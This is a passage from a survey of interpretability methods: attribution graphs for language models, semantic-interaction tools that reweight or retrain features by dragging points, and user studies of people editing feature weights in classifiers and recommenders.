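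Ameisen and colleagues give scores of 0.80 and 0.61 for one graph before pruning. Pruning lowers the scores, since the removed nodes now count as errors. These are the results for one acronym prompt:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph that someone can take in at a glance may therefore leave out almost half of what went into the important nodes.

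Some graphs omit what a reader wants to know. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B. The graph linked the answer to a feature for text following "(B)" but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The explanation lay in the attention weights, which the method holds fixed. In another case, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled text. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

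The graph also omits inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and familiar names suppress them. A reader needs to know that these features are off to understand why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers found these inactive features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

Lindsey and colleagues write that the key mechanisms can "pop out in under ten minutes" for a trained eye, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Anthropic elsewhere estimates a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. The method's developers made these estimates, so a beginner would presumably need longer. Lindsey and colleagues also warn against relying on the graphs for safety checks, because the graphs have a significant chance of missing the important part of the computation.

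### Public tools and newer graphs

Anyone can now make these graphs for some open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free code library and an interface on Neuronpedia. A user enters a prompt, and the site draws the graph. Clicking on a node shows the feature's label and example passages, and the user can group nodes and share the result. Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025) announced that users could also change features in the graph, so they can test an arrow as soon as they notice it.

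By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations. Several groups had repeated the original findings on other models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, also gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, and has a direct path from Dallas to Austin as well.

The joint report also notes that a graph records a single run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Another limitation it describes is that transcoders can break up the geometry of a representation. Other research suggests that models place numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, but the graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Editing one of these features might change a few sums but not the model's general method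 of addition.

**Attention.** Newer graphs include some of what the original method held fixed. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a version by the research group OpenMOSS that adds triangular nodes for attention. It is available on Neuronpedia for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Clicking on a triangular node shows which pairs of features led the model to move information from one token to another. The graph of the wartime question lacked this information.

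Another approach is to simplify the model's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that each token drew on fewer others. In ten graphs, about a sixteenth as many links between tokens were then enough to explain 90% of attention's role. The graphs are easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, not the original.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses the language model GPT-5 mini to describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the system found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the answer more likely.

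Patel and colleagues also compared the system's groups with human ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a description of each group and tried to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 81% of the time with automated groups of similar size to the human ones, and 67% with the human groups. The test may favour the automated groups, because the system sorts features by their descriptions alone, whereas people also consider what each feature does in the graph. In arithmetic problems, the automated labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

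The main benefit may be in deciding which graphs a person should inspect. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had a model choose ten for review and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the sentence did not mention water, which suggests that Gemma was already preparing to output a river's name.

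Other systems group features by what they do rather than by how a model describes them. *ADAG* (2026) compares the features' attribution patterns, while *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares how features respond to a set of related prompts.

**Other models.** *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traced circuits in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the 50% for Anthropic's research model, because the prompts were different and Anthropic had removed the easy ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the graphs to models that process both images and text, but human experts still had to work out the final circuit.

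Some researchers build their graphs from the model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder. Arora and colleagues did this and found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task. *ADAG* uses the same kind of graph. It leaves the model's calculation of the output intact and simplifies only the backward calculation that assigns contributions. This removes the risk that a transcoder has learned a different method from the neurons it replaces, although the contributions are still approximations.

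### Whether the graphs are too tidy

Every step from the model to a published diagram removes detail, so the diagram may look more orderly than the computation it describes. In a graph about Michael Jordan, for instance, Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in the group for the player even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They include such features when the relevant part of their meaning fits the prompt. A reader who sees only the group's name would not expect an edit to the group to affect how the model handles "synergy".

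The cross-layer transcoder can also simplify the computation before the graph is drawn. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read but hid the reinforcement. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does use this reinforcement, their graph misrepresents it.

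*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects more generally that an attribution graph explains the substitute model first, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Matching outputs can't establish faithfulness, because different mechanisms may produce the same outputs on every test.

Lindsey and colleagues accept much of this. They call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications" and treat the graphs as hypotheses. They published the full interactive graphs alongside the diagrams, and settled on labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. Their main defence is that the interventions were done in the original model. If the "Texas" features had nothing to do with the answer, replacing them with "California" features should not have produced "Sacramento".

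This is good evidence for the arrows that the researchers tested, but weaker evidence for the diagram as a whole, because confirming one arrow doesn't show that the missing ones are unimportant. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to push features well beyond zero to change the answer. These choices are reasonable for finding out whether a mechanism exists, but they make it easier to confirm an explanation than to refute it.

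Someone planning an edit needs a stricter test that fixes the strength and layer in advance and records everything that changes, including the features that pruning removed. Li came closer to this by fixing the edits beforehand and measuring every feature in the next layer. A full test would also measure how the edit changes the model's answers to other prompts, because a graph for one question about Dallas can't show what else the "Texas" features do.

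## Changing feature weights by moving points on a plot

An attribution graph can help someone predict what an edit will do, but they still need a control to make the edit. A slider for each feature only helps people who know which feature to change. Someone looking at a plot of animals may think the zebra belongs nearer to the horse than to the tiger without knowing which recorded attributes would put it there. In semantic interaction, the person drags the zebra towards the horse, and software works out which feature weights would produce the new layout. *A Bidirectional Pipeline for Semantic Interaction*, by Dowling, Wenskovitch and colleagues, describes this as adjusting a model's parameters indirectly by manipulating its visual output.

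In the original method, the weights are part of a similarity measure, so changing them rearranges the plot but doesn't alter any neural network that supplied the features. Some newer systems retrain the network when a person moves a point. This lets the person do more by moving a point, but makes the effects harder to check.

### Working out weights from a layout

In an ordinary visualisation, people see only a plot of an algorithm's summary of the data, and the algorithm's constraints may have hidden a structure that matters to them. To address this, Leman, House and colleagues (2013), in *Visual to Parametric Interaction (V2PI)*, fed people's changes to the plot back into the algorithm as new settings. Andromeda, a tool from Virginia Tech, applies this approach to multidimensional scaling.

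*Bridging cognitive gaps between user and model in interactive dimension reduction* (Wang, Wenskovitch and colleagues, 2021) describes the two calculations that Andromeda performs. Both use the weighted distance dᵢⱼ(w) = √(Σₖ wₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²), where xᵢₖ is item i's value for feature k. To draw the plot, Andromeda keeps the weights fixed and looks for the positions yᵢ that minimise the stress, which measures how much the distances on the plot differ from these weighted distances.

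When a user drags some points to new positions yᵢ*, Andromeda solves the inverse problem. It keeps those positions fixed and looks for the weights that minimise

Σ (‖yᵢ* − yⱼ*‖ − dᵢⱼ(w))²

This sum covers only the points the user moved or selected. Andromeda then redraws the whole plot with the new weights, so points the user never touched move too.

Suppose the data contain two features, size and stripes. The zebra's values are (0.8, 1), the horse's are (0.9, 0) and the tiger's are (0.6, 1). With both weights at 1, the zebra is close to the tiger and far from the horse. The user drags the three animals into a line, with the zebra between the other two and closer to the horse.

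| Pair | Distance with weights (1, 1) | Distance after the drag |
|---|---|---|
| zebra–horse | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| zebra–tiger | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| horse–tiger | 1.04 | 0.3 |

The zebra and the tiger have the same value for stripes, so only size can separate them. They differ in size by 0.2, and the user put them 0.2 apart, so the weight for size must be 1. The zebra and the horse differ in size by 0.1, which is the whole distance between them on the plot, so the weight for stripes must be 0. The horse and the tiger differ in size by 0.3, which also matches their distance on the plot. The weights (1, 0) reproduce the user's layout exactly, and the stress for these three animals falls from 1.37 to 0. On the redrawn plot, size alone determines where every other animal goes, so a small striped fish would end up far from the zebra.

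### Why a drag is ambiguous

Now suppose there is a third feature, speed, and each of the three animals happens to have the same value for speed as for size. The squared distance between two of them is

(w_size + w_speed) × (difference in size)² + w_stripes × (difference in stripes)²

Only the sum of the size and speed weights matters. Putting all the weight on size, all of it on speed, or splitting it 30 to 70 would fit the drag equally well, so the layout doesn't show which feature the person had in mind. The sliders will still show one particular split, but which one depends on how the software searches for a solution.

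If size and speed match for the animals that the user dragged, the split of weight between the two features affects the plot only when size and speed differ for other animals. For example, an elephant with a size of 1.0 and a speed of 0.4 would be 0.1 from the horse if all the weight were on size and 0.5 if it were all on speed.

The same thing can happen with real data. *Evaluating Differences in Insights from Interactive Dimensionality Reduction Visualizations* (Taylor, Kodali and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a squirrel and a Siamese cat are dragged to one place and an elephant and a blue whale to another. Andromeda gave furriness a high weight. This is a reasonable solution, but a user who had arranged the four animals by size would find the remaining animals sorted by fur.

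Moving more points helps, since n points provide n(n − 1)/2 distances. But the animal data that Andromeda's developers often use have 85 attributes, and six animals provide only 15 distances, so many different sets of weights will usually fit about equally well. Wang and colleagues call this underspecification and consider it a common problem in systems that learn from how people interact with a plot. A user can catch a wrong guess by looking at the sliders after the drag, but only if the features have names the user understands.

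### How people use Andromeda

Andromeda has a slider for each feature beside the plot, so users can set the weights directly or drag points and see how the sliders change. In a controlled study published in 2018, its developers compared sliders, dragging, and both together among people who weren't experts in statistical algorithms. They concluded that sliders and dragging serve different but complementary purposes.

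Taylor and colleagues studied 152 students in an introductory statistics course. Each class group used a version of Andromeda with sliders, dragging, both or neither. Students wrote down three insights about the animals before using the tool and three more afterwards. Students with sliders mentioned more variables than students who dragged points, and used words such as "weight" and "increase" more often. Students who dragged points mentioned more individual animals and used words such as "similar" and "far" more often.

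People therefore seem to pay more attention to features when they use sliders and to items when they drag points. Someone who wants to correct how a model uses its features might find dragging easier but learn less about the features. The evidence is limited because Taylor and colleagues counted words and didn't check whether the insights were correct. They also assigned whole class groups, not individual students, to each version. The average number of variables in a student's answer rose from 0.85 to 2.06, but it also rose in the group that could not change the weights, so the controls can't explain the whole increase.

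*Designing and Evaluating Object-Level Interaction to Support Human-Model Communication in Data Analysis* (2016), a dissertation on Andromeda, describes a series of user studies, each of which revealed usability problems that the next design was meant to fix. Wang and colleagues identified three remaining problems: people misunderstood which points counted, what the axes meant and how to make a cluster.

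If a user drags the zebra away from the giraffe and towards the rabbit without also selecting those two animals, Andromeda uses only the zebra, and a single point provides no distances to learn from. Users often assume that the giraffe and the rabbit are included automatically. Including every animal on the plot would be slow, and the many unchanged distances would outweigh the few that the user cared about.

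Wang and colleagues redesigned the display to show which points count. When a user moves or selects a point, it turns orange and comes to the foreground, while the others fade to grey. Lines from the point under the cursor to the other selected points show whether each distance has grown or shrunk relative to the rest. The researchers compared the two versions with 69 undergraduates who had already learned about dimension reduction, 33 using the original and 36 the redesign. The table shows how many gave a correct answer or selected the correct animals.

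| Task | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Make three clusters of two animals | 54.5% | 80.5% |
| Say which animals Andromeda will use | 60.0% | 85.3% |
| Make one cluster of three animals | 56.3% | 81.3% |

This is a clear improvement from a fairly simple change, although almost a fifth of the students still made mistakes when creating clusters. The test measured whether students gave Andromeda the right input, not whether the resulting weights matched what they meant, so it provides little evidence about the ambiguity between features such as size and speed.

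The axes also confused people, who tried to match them to particular features, as in an ordinary scatter plot. Rotating the whole plot changes none of the distances, so the horizontal and vertical directions have no fixed meaning. In the redesign, hovering over a slider resizes each dot according to its value for that feature. Wang and colleagues tried this with eight people, four for each version. Those with the new display could quickly find the animal with the highest value for a feature, while those without it often checked the dots one by one, and one of them missed the right answer. Another user of the original version said, "I didn't realize how to use the dimension sliders until I almost finished". None of the eight thought the new display explained what the axes meant.

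Clusters are difficult to make because only relative distances matter. If the user in the worked example took the layout with weights (1, 0) and halved all three distances, the weights (0.25, 0) would fit exactly, and the new plot would be the old one at half the scale. Pulling a few points together, though the natural way to make a cluster, therefore gives Andromeda almost no information. In one example, a user dragged a German shepherd, an otter and a dolphin together, but the updated plot spread them out again because the user had not moved anything farther away for comparison.

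The redesigned version supplies a comparison automatically. If the distances between the moved points have all shrunk or all grown, it picks three untouched animals at random and adds the distances between them to the sum, so that the new weights should preserve those distances. In simulations, this produced tighter clusters than the original version did. It also allowed users to move just two points, whereas the original Andromeda required at least three. When the students had to compare two animals, 27 of the 28 who used the redesign did so by dragging. With the original version, six of 26 worked around the three-point minimum by selecting extra animals at random.

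However, different random sets of three animals led to very different clusters from the same drag, and Wang and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing good sets. They suggest running the calculation several times and keeping the best cluster. That would give users the layout they asked for, but the weights would be a less trustworthy guide to what users meant, because the weights would partly depend on which animals were chosen at random.

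### Dragging photographs to find learned features

The students in these studies worked with named attributes. A neural network's features usually have no names, which makes sliders hard to use and dragging points more appealing. So far, the evidence that dragging works with learned features comes mainly from demonstrations and simulated users.

Bian, Wenskovitch and North (2020) adapted Andromeda for photographs in *DeepVA*. They took ResNet-18, a standard image model, removed the last layer, which names the object, and ran each photograph through the remaining layers. This produced a vector of 512 activations, each of which became a feature with its own slider. The model itself stayed fixed.

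In one demonstration, the researchers loaded 50 photographs of deer and 50 of birds. The plot already separated the two groups fairly well with all the weights equal. The researchers dragged three deer to one corner and three other photographs to the opposite corner, and the system raised the weights of features 10, 391 and 511. They then tried the sliders for these features one at a time and found that feature 10 alone was enough to arrange the photographs from deer to birds.

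Combining the two controls this way was sensible because six photographs provide only 15 distances for setting 512 weights. Dragging the photographs could therefore suggest some relevant features but not show which of them mattered. Moving each slider separately tested the suggestions. Moving a single slider can also help people name its feature, because the pictures at either end of the plot show what the feature distinguishes.

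With 50 deer that had antlers and 50 that didn't, the same approach led to feature 244. The nine deer with the highest values for this feature had antlers, and the nine with the lowest did not. This supports the label "antlers" for photographs of deer. The feature might also respond to bare branches, which have a similar shape, or to something else that male deer have in common. Testing it on pictures without deer would help show whether it does.

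*DeepVA* compared the network's features with two older kinds, one based on colours and the other on small local patterns. The researchers tried to use each kind to separate ground from sky or sea, deer from birds, and deer with antlers from deer without. The network's features worked for all three tasks. Colours worked only for the ground task. Local patterns mostly worked for the ground and deer-versus-bird tasks, but those took more than 30 interactions each, and the researchers gave up on the antler task.

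In all nine of these cases, the researchers did the dragging themselves, which is a weakness. They knew what they were looking for and judged by eye when the layout was good enough. The results show that developers can find a feature for antlers with their own tool, but not that other people could do it or would notice if the drag led them to the wrong feature.

### Retraining a model to match a drag

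Reweighting can only emphasise properties that a model's features already capture. In *DeepSI*, Bian and North (2021) therefore let the drag change the model. They used BERT, which turns each document into a vector of 768 numbers. If hᵢ(θ) is the vector for document i, and θ stands for BERT's 110 million internal parameters, the system adjusts θ to minimise

Σ (‖yᵢ* − yⱼ*‖ − ‖hᵢ(θ) − hⱼ(θ)‖)²

This is the same inverse problem as before, except that the system solves for BERT's parameters instead of feature weights. It changes the vectors until their ordinary distances match the layout, rather than giving some features more weight in the distance calculation.

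The researchers tried both approaches on 62 research articles about COVID-19, chosen by an expert to cover four risk factors: cancer, kidney disease, neurological disorders and smoking. The first plot mixed the topics together. The researchers dragged three articles on each topic to its own corner and gave the same layout to a system that retrained BERT and to one that only reweighted BERT's 768 features. Retraining sorted all 62 articles into four correct groups. Reweighting left the groups overlapping even after more drags, although it could separate two topics when the researchers dragged only articles on those two.

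Bian and North then replaced the person with a program that was given the correct categories. In each round, it chose three documents from every category at random, set the target distance to 0 between documents in the same category and √2 between all others, and updated the model. They scored each plot by how often a document's five nearest neighbours correctly predicted its category. After 200 rounds, retraining reached an accuracy of about 90% or more on film reviews, papers from visualisation conferences and posts to online discussion groups. With reweighting, accuracy stayed below 80% on the film reviews, which had only two categories, and barely improved on the other two collections.

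The difference is large, but the score included documents the program had already used to train the model, so this is not a held-out test. At three random reviews per category in each round, the program would have used about half of the film reviews by the end. This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result, since accuracy rose quickly, while most documents were still unused. The simulated user could also ask for layouts that a real user could not make. The discussion posts covered four topics, and four groups can't all be the same distance apart on a flat plot.

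Lin, Faust and North (2024) did the same for photographs in *ImageSI*, this time retraining ResNet-18. In their example, the original model grouped pictures of sharks and snakes by animal. They wanted to group the pictures by whether the animal's mouth was open, so they dragged eight pictures of open-mouthed animals to one corner and eight of closed-mouthed animals to the opposite corner, with four sharks and four snakes in each set. Mixing the animals made the drag less ambiguous, because the type of animal could not explain the layout.

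Reweighting the existing features mostly failed to separate open mouths from closed ones. Retraining the model worked better, and Lin and colleagues tested two methods. The first trains the model to match the exact distances between the points the user dragged, as in *DeepSI*. The second uses the drag only to determine which pictures belong together. It trains the model to place a picture closer to one the user put near it than to one the user put far away. The second method gave the cleanest separation and still kept sharks and snakes in different parts of each group.

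They also ran a simulation with 40 pictures, ten of each combination of animal and mouth. The score measures how much closer pictures are to their own group than to the other. It is 1 when the other group is typically twice as far away, and 0 when the groups overlap. Reweighting never scored much above 0.3, while both kinds of retraining ended at about 0.65. A drag like the one in the example would include 16 of the 40 pictures, so here too the score partly measures how well the model reproduces what it was given.

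Retraining has disadvantages that these scores don't measure. After reweighting, a user can see on the sliders which features the system has chosen and set them back to 1, but retraining produces no short list to inspect. Bian and North acknowledge that their prototype shows only the plot and nothing else about the state of the model. If every open-mouthed shark the user dragged had been photographed above water, the model might have learned to recognise the surface of the sea instead of open mouths, and the new layout could look just as convincing. Retraining can also change how the model represents items that aren't on the plot. The experiments in *DeepSI* and *ImageSI* didn't measure such side effects.

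A retrained model also carries each change over to the next drag. This helps someone gradually refine one idea, but Lin and colleagues warn that unrelated or contradictory drags may make the model's features worse. They consider reweighting better for quick, separate questions, because each drag starts from the same features.

Another drawback is that the software must calculate the layout from scratch whenever the model changes, so a small update may rearrange the whole plot. *NeuralSI* (Bian, Faust and North, 2023) replaced multidimensional scaling with a small neural network that learns to place the points. The network was faster and could add new documents without recalculating the rest, though it captured what the user wanted slightly less accurately.

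All of these systems might do worse in a test with real users. The simulated users always selected the right items, but more than 40% of the students who tried to make clusters with the original version of Andromeda did not.

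## What happens when people edit the weights of named features

The experiments in which people dragged points rarely included a held-out test, so they provide little evidence about the fifth premise, that people choose changes that improve a model on unseen cases. Researchers have tested this premise most directly on simpler models whose features are words. Anyone can read a word without relying on someone else's label, and researchers can easily count a model's errors before and after an edit. These models should be easier for people to improve than a large network whose features they can barely name.

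Most of these experiments let people delete a word, which sets its weight to zero, or mark a word as important. Few let people set exact weights.

### An editable profile in a news recommender

YourNews was a research system that recommended news articles by comparing them with a profile of the user's interests. *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues, 2007) describes a profile made up of the 100 most heavily weighted words from articles the user had opened. The system ranked new articles by their cosine similarity to this profile, so an article that shared many of the important words appeared near the top of the list.

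In one version, users could see the profile, with larger type for larger weights. They could click a word to remove it or type in a new one, and the recommendations changed immediately. An earlier study by Waern had found that editing improved poor profiles but typically damaged good ones. Users in that study had to wait to see the effect of an edit, and Ahn and colleagues expected instant results to help people learn from their mistakes.

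Ten graduate students acted as information analysts and collected passages for reports on two subjects, school shootings and contaminated food. Each student used the editable version for one subject and a version with a hidden profile for the other. They spent 15 minutes on each subject in each of two sessions. Annotators then judged which articles were relevant.

| Measure | Editable profile | Hidden profile |
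|---|---|---|
| Share of items in the reports that were relevant | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Share of main events covered, contaminated food | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Share of main events covered, school shootings | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The recommendations were also worse with the editable profile. The student with the worst recommendations had removed 15 words and added one, and only 30% of the top 20 articles on that student's lists were relevant. The two students with the best recommendations, 94% and 100% relevant, had not edited their profiles.

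Ahn and colleagues found that the number of edits best predicted the quality of the recommendations when they counted each removal about four times as heavily as an addition. They treat this as some evidence that removals did about four times as much harm. The figure is fragile because it is based on only five students for each subject, and the student who removed 15 words largely determines the result for school shootings. Poor recommendations may also have partly caused the edits, since they give people more reason to edit. Some students may have removed words to get rid of stories that they had already read but the system kept recommending.

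The comparison between the two versions is better evidence because the version each student used for each subject was chosen at random, though the sample was only ten people. On average, the students rated the editable version slightly higher for overall experience, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their average ratings for confidence in the system were identical. Ahn and colleagues suspect that the students couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. If so, seeing the result of an edit immediately would not have helped them.

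### Editing a classifier of film reviews

A score on the screen might help people who can't judge the results by eye. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested this in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* with 25 university researchers and students who had taken a machine learning course or built models themselves. The model was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. It used about 6,460 words and short phrases to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

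Each participant received a model trained on 400 reviews. While editing, the participant saw the model's scores on another 100 reviews, the development set. Wu and colleagues held out 2,500 more reviews for the test.

The participants judged 56 of the most informative words, one at a time. For each word, they saw ten short extracts from reviews and the model's scores with and without the word. If they deleted it, the software retrained the model before showing the next word. On average, they deleted about 28 of the 56.

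The scores were F1 scores, which combine precision P, the share of the model's positive answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of truly positive reviews that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Reviews used for the score | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Development set, shown to participants | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Held-out test | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The drop on the held-out test was too small to distinguish from no change, but someone watching the screen would have believed the model had improved by four points.

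Overfitting happens when a model adapts to accidents of the data used to build or adjust it. Software often overfits during training, but people can also cause overfitting by editing weights by hand. With only 100 development reviews, each changed answer moves the share of correct answers by one percentage point. If deleting a word happens to fix two of those reviews, the score rises by about 0.02, even if the deletion makes no difference to any other review. After many such edits, the lucky gains add up on the development set but don't carry over to new reviews.

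The participants, however, relied mainly on their own knowledge of language, which is what human editing is supposed to contribute, and less on the score. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues asked 100 online workers to judge words shown with invented scores. For example, workers were told that including "amazing" would lower a model's score from 94 to 52. A word's emotional strength affected their decisions about three times as much as the score did, and the 25 practitioners followed nearly the same pattern.

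This knowledge may not have helped partly because the participants had no way to give it to the model. Marking "awful" as relevant changed nothing, because the model already included the word. They could change the model only by removing information. Some participants did end up with a better model, but Wu and colleagues could not find anything in their choices that explained it.

### Why a sensible deletion can fail

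A deletion can also fail because the weight on a word depends on what other features the model has. Suppose a company uses a program to recognise emails that ask for a refund. The feature x₁ is 1 if the email contains the word "refund" and 0 otherwise. The feature x₂ is 1 if it contains "RFD-7", a code that the company's web form adds to refund requests. The two nearly always occur together, and the program's formula is

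score = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

The program treats an email as a refund request if its score is above 0.7. A typical request scores 1.0. Someone looking through the weights sees no reason why "RFD-7" should matter and deletes it. A typical request now scores 0.5, so the program misses nearly all refund requests.

If the company refits the program after the deletion, the weight on "refund" will rise to about 1.0 and the program will work as before. The original weight was only 0.5 because the two features split a total weight of about 1.0. Many training methods favour such splits by penalising the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while weights of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1.

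Without such a penalty, the program could just as well have learned weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which also give a typical request a score of 1.0. A person might then conclude that the code counts against an email being a refund request. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, as with size and speed in the zebra and horse example.

Refitting repairs the damage, but it can also defeat the purpose of the edit. Suppose a lender deletes applicants' postcodes from a model because they reveal too much about ethnicity. If the model also contains the name of each applicant's neighbourhood, refitting will move the weight to that feature, and the predictions will hardly change even though the list of features looks better.

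Wu and colleagues retrained their model after each deletion, so it could shift weight to other features. Deleting a word also left phrases containing that word in the model. This may be another reason the participants' decisions had so little effect on the held-out test.

### Word hints when labelled examples are scarce

People's knowledge of words is more useful when a model has little data to learn from. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2005), in *InterActive Feature Selection*, first measured how much a perfect choice of words could help. They used a program with the correct label for every document to pick the most predictive words. In one task, the classifier had to tell messages about cars from messages about motorcycles. With seven labelled messages, restricting it to the best words raised its F1 score from 0.431 to 0.724. With 22, the gain was smaller, from 0.758 to 0.860. With 1,000,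 a classifier that used every word reached 0.899.

They then tested whether people could find these words. Eight people, six of them graduate students, looked at the 20 most predictive words for a topic mixed with less useful ones. They found 65% of the predictive words on average, while a classifier that had seen 50 labelled documents found 38%. The participants took about 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to label a document. The researchers had chosen topics that an ordinary person would understand, so people would probably do worse on more specialised ones.

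When someone marked a word as relevant, Raghavan and colleagues' software multiplied that word's values by 10 and left the other words unchanged. A classifier that favours small weights will then rely more on the marked word, because a small weight on it now has ten times the effect. People couldn't delete words, so the classifier can still learn to use a useful word that someone overlooks. Raghavan and colleagues replayed people's choices while the classifier learned, and found that asking about both words and documents significantly improved the classifier. Wu and colleagues caution that this evaluation lacked separate development and test sets.

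*End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes a larger study of 43 people with no background in machine learning. They read 24 messages from online discussion groups, six on each of four topics: computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. They had 12 minutes to highlight any words, phrases or punctuation they thought would identify a topic. On average they suggested 32 features, about 40% of which were new to the software, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or the combination of "for sale" with a dollar sign.

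The researchers gave these suggestions to several learning methods and tested them on other messages. With ordinary training on the 24 labelled messages, every method did significantly better with people's suggestions than without them. Das and colleagues' own method used the suggestions to adjust how it measured the distance between messages. If a new message contained words that a participant had linked to medicine, the training messages about medicine counted as closer to it and had more influence on the answer.

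The gains were smaller than those from ideal features, in some cases by about ten percentage points. People tended to choose words related to a topic in meaning, but these were not always the most predictive. For example, none of the 43 participants chose "writes", the best single word for recognising the medical messages. Ignoring "writes" reduced accuracy somewhat on these messages, but it might be wise if the classifier must also handle medical texts from elsewhere.

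People's suggestions did not help every method. One of the methods that also learned from a large pool of unlabelled messages did worse with the participants' suggestions than a standard classifier that used neither the suggestions nor the pool. The same method had done well with ideal words. Das and colleagues concluded that researchers need to test such methods with words from real users.

A third favourable result comes from EluciDebug, a system that lets people add words, remove them and change their weights. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) compared this kind of feedback with the usual method of labelling more examples. According to Wu and colleagues, the system's explanations helped participants understand the classifier better and improve it more effectively, and F1 scores generally rose as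 participants gave more feedback. Wu and colleagues also point out that EluciDebug had no separate development set, so people could overfit to the test data without any sign of it.

### When people repeat what the display shows

Even useful feedback can contain information already in the model. If a display shows that the model gives a word a large weight, people may agree that the word is important partly because they have just seen that weight. Software that treats their answer as independent evidence will then count the same training data twice.

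Daee, Peltola and colleagues measured this effect and corrected for it in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017). Their model predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products on Amazon. It had more features (824 words and phrases) than training examples (500 reviews). Participants used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 words and phrases was relevant to the rating. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's own estimates for another 22. The researchers excluded three of the original 48 participants for skipping most of the questions or finishing too quickly.

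The correction uses odds, which are the probability that a word is relevant divided by the probability that it isn't:

new evidence from the person = odds in the person's answer / odds on the display

If the display shows a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4) and the person also answers 0.8, the ratio of the person's odds to the displayed odds is 1. The person has added no information, so the model's estimate stays at 0.8. Without the correction, the software would multiply the two odds to get 16 and raise the estimate to 0.94.

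The correction also gives more weight to disagreement. If the display shows 0.2 and the person answers 0.8, the odds are 0.25 and 4, so the ratio is 16. Multiplying the model's odds by 16 gives 4, and the estimate becomes 0.8, as the person intended. Without the correction, the odds would be 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the estimate would rise only to 0.5.

On 4,649 held-out reviews, the model's average squared error was 1.835 without any feedback. The table shows the average error with it.

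| Starting position of the sliders | Feedback as given | Feedback after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.749 | not applicable |
| The model's estimate | 1.744 | 1.705 |

Feedback reduced the error by about 5%, or about 7% with the correction. The correction helped for all 22 participants who saw the model's estimates. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people can improve a model by judging its features, but everyone worked with the same 500 training reviews, so the gain might differ with another sample.

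Daee and colleagues had about as many training reviews as Wu and colleagues, so the amount of data can't explain why one group of participants improved the model and the other didn't. The form of the feedback may matter more. Daee and colleagues' participants, who worked with kitchen reviews, could mark a word as relevant even when the model had rated it as unlikely to be. For example, the model estimated a 16% chance that "recommend" was relevant, and participants who saw this estimate put the chance at 74% on average.

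### How the amount of data affects an edit

Wu and colleagues used simulations to study more conditions than they could test with people. In each run, a simulated user edited a classifier until the user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row. The simulated users decided whether to accept a change using the emotional strength of a word, the development score or a mixture of the two, based on the choices of the 25 practitioners. They edited in one of three ways: deleting words, replacing a word with longer phrases that contained it, or changing the features that had caused particular mistakes. The longer phrases could in principle make a feature more precise, since "destroy terrorism" and "destroy the movie" suggest opposite opinions.

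The researchers combined the three ways of deciding and three ways of editing with three collections of text, three amounts of data, three learning methods and four strengths of the penalty that limits overfitting. They ran each combination 100 times, for 97,200 runs in total. On average, none of the ways of deciding or editing improved the score on held-out data.

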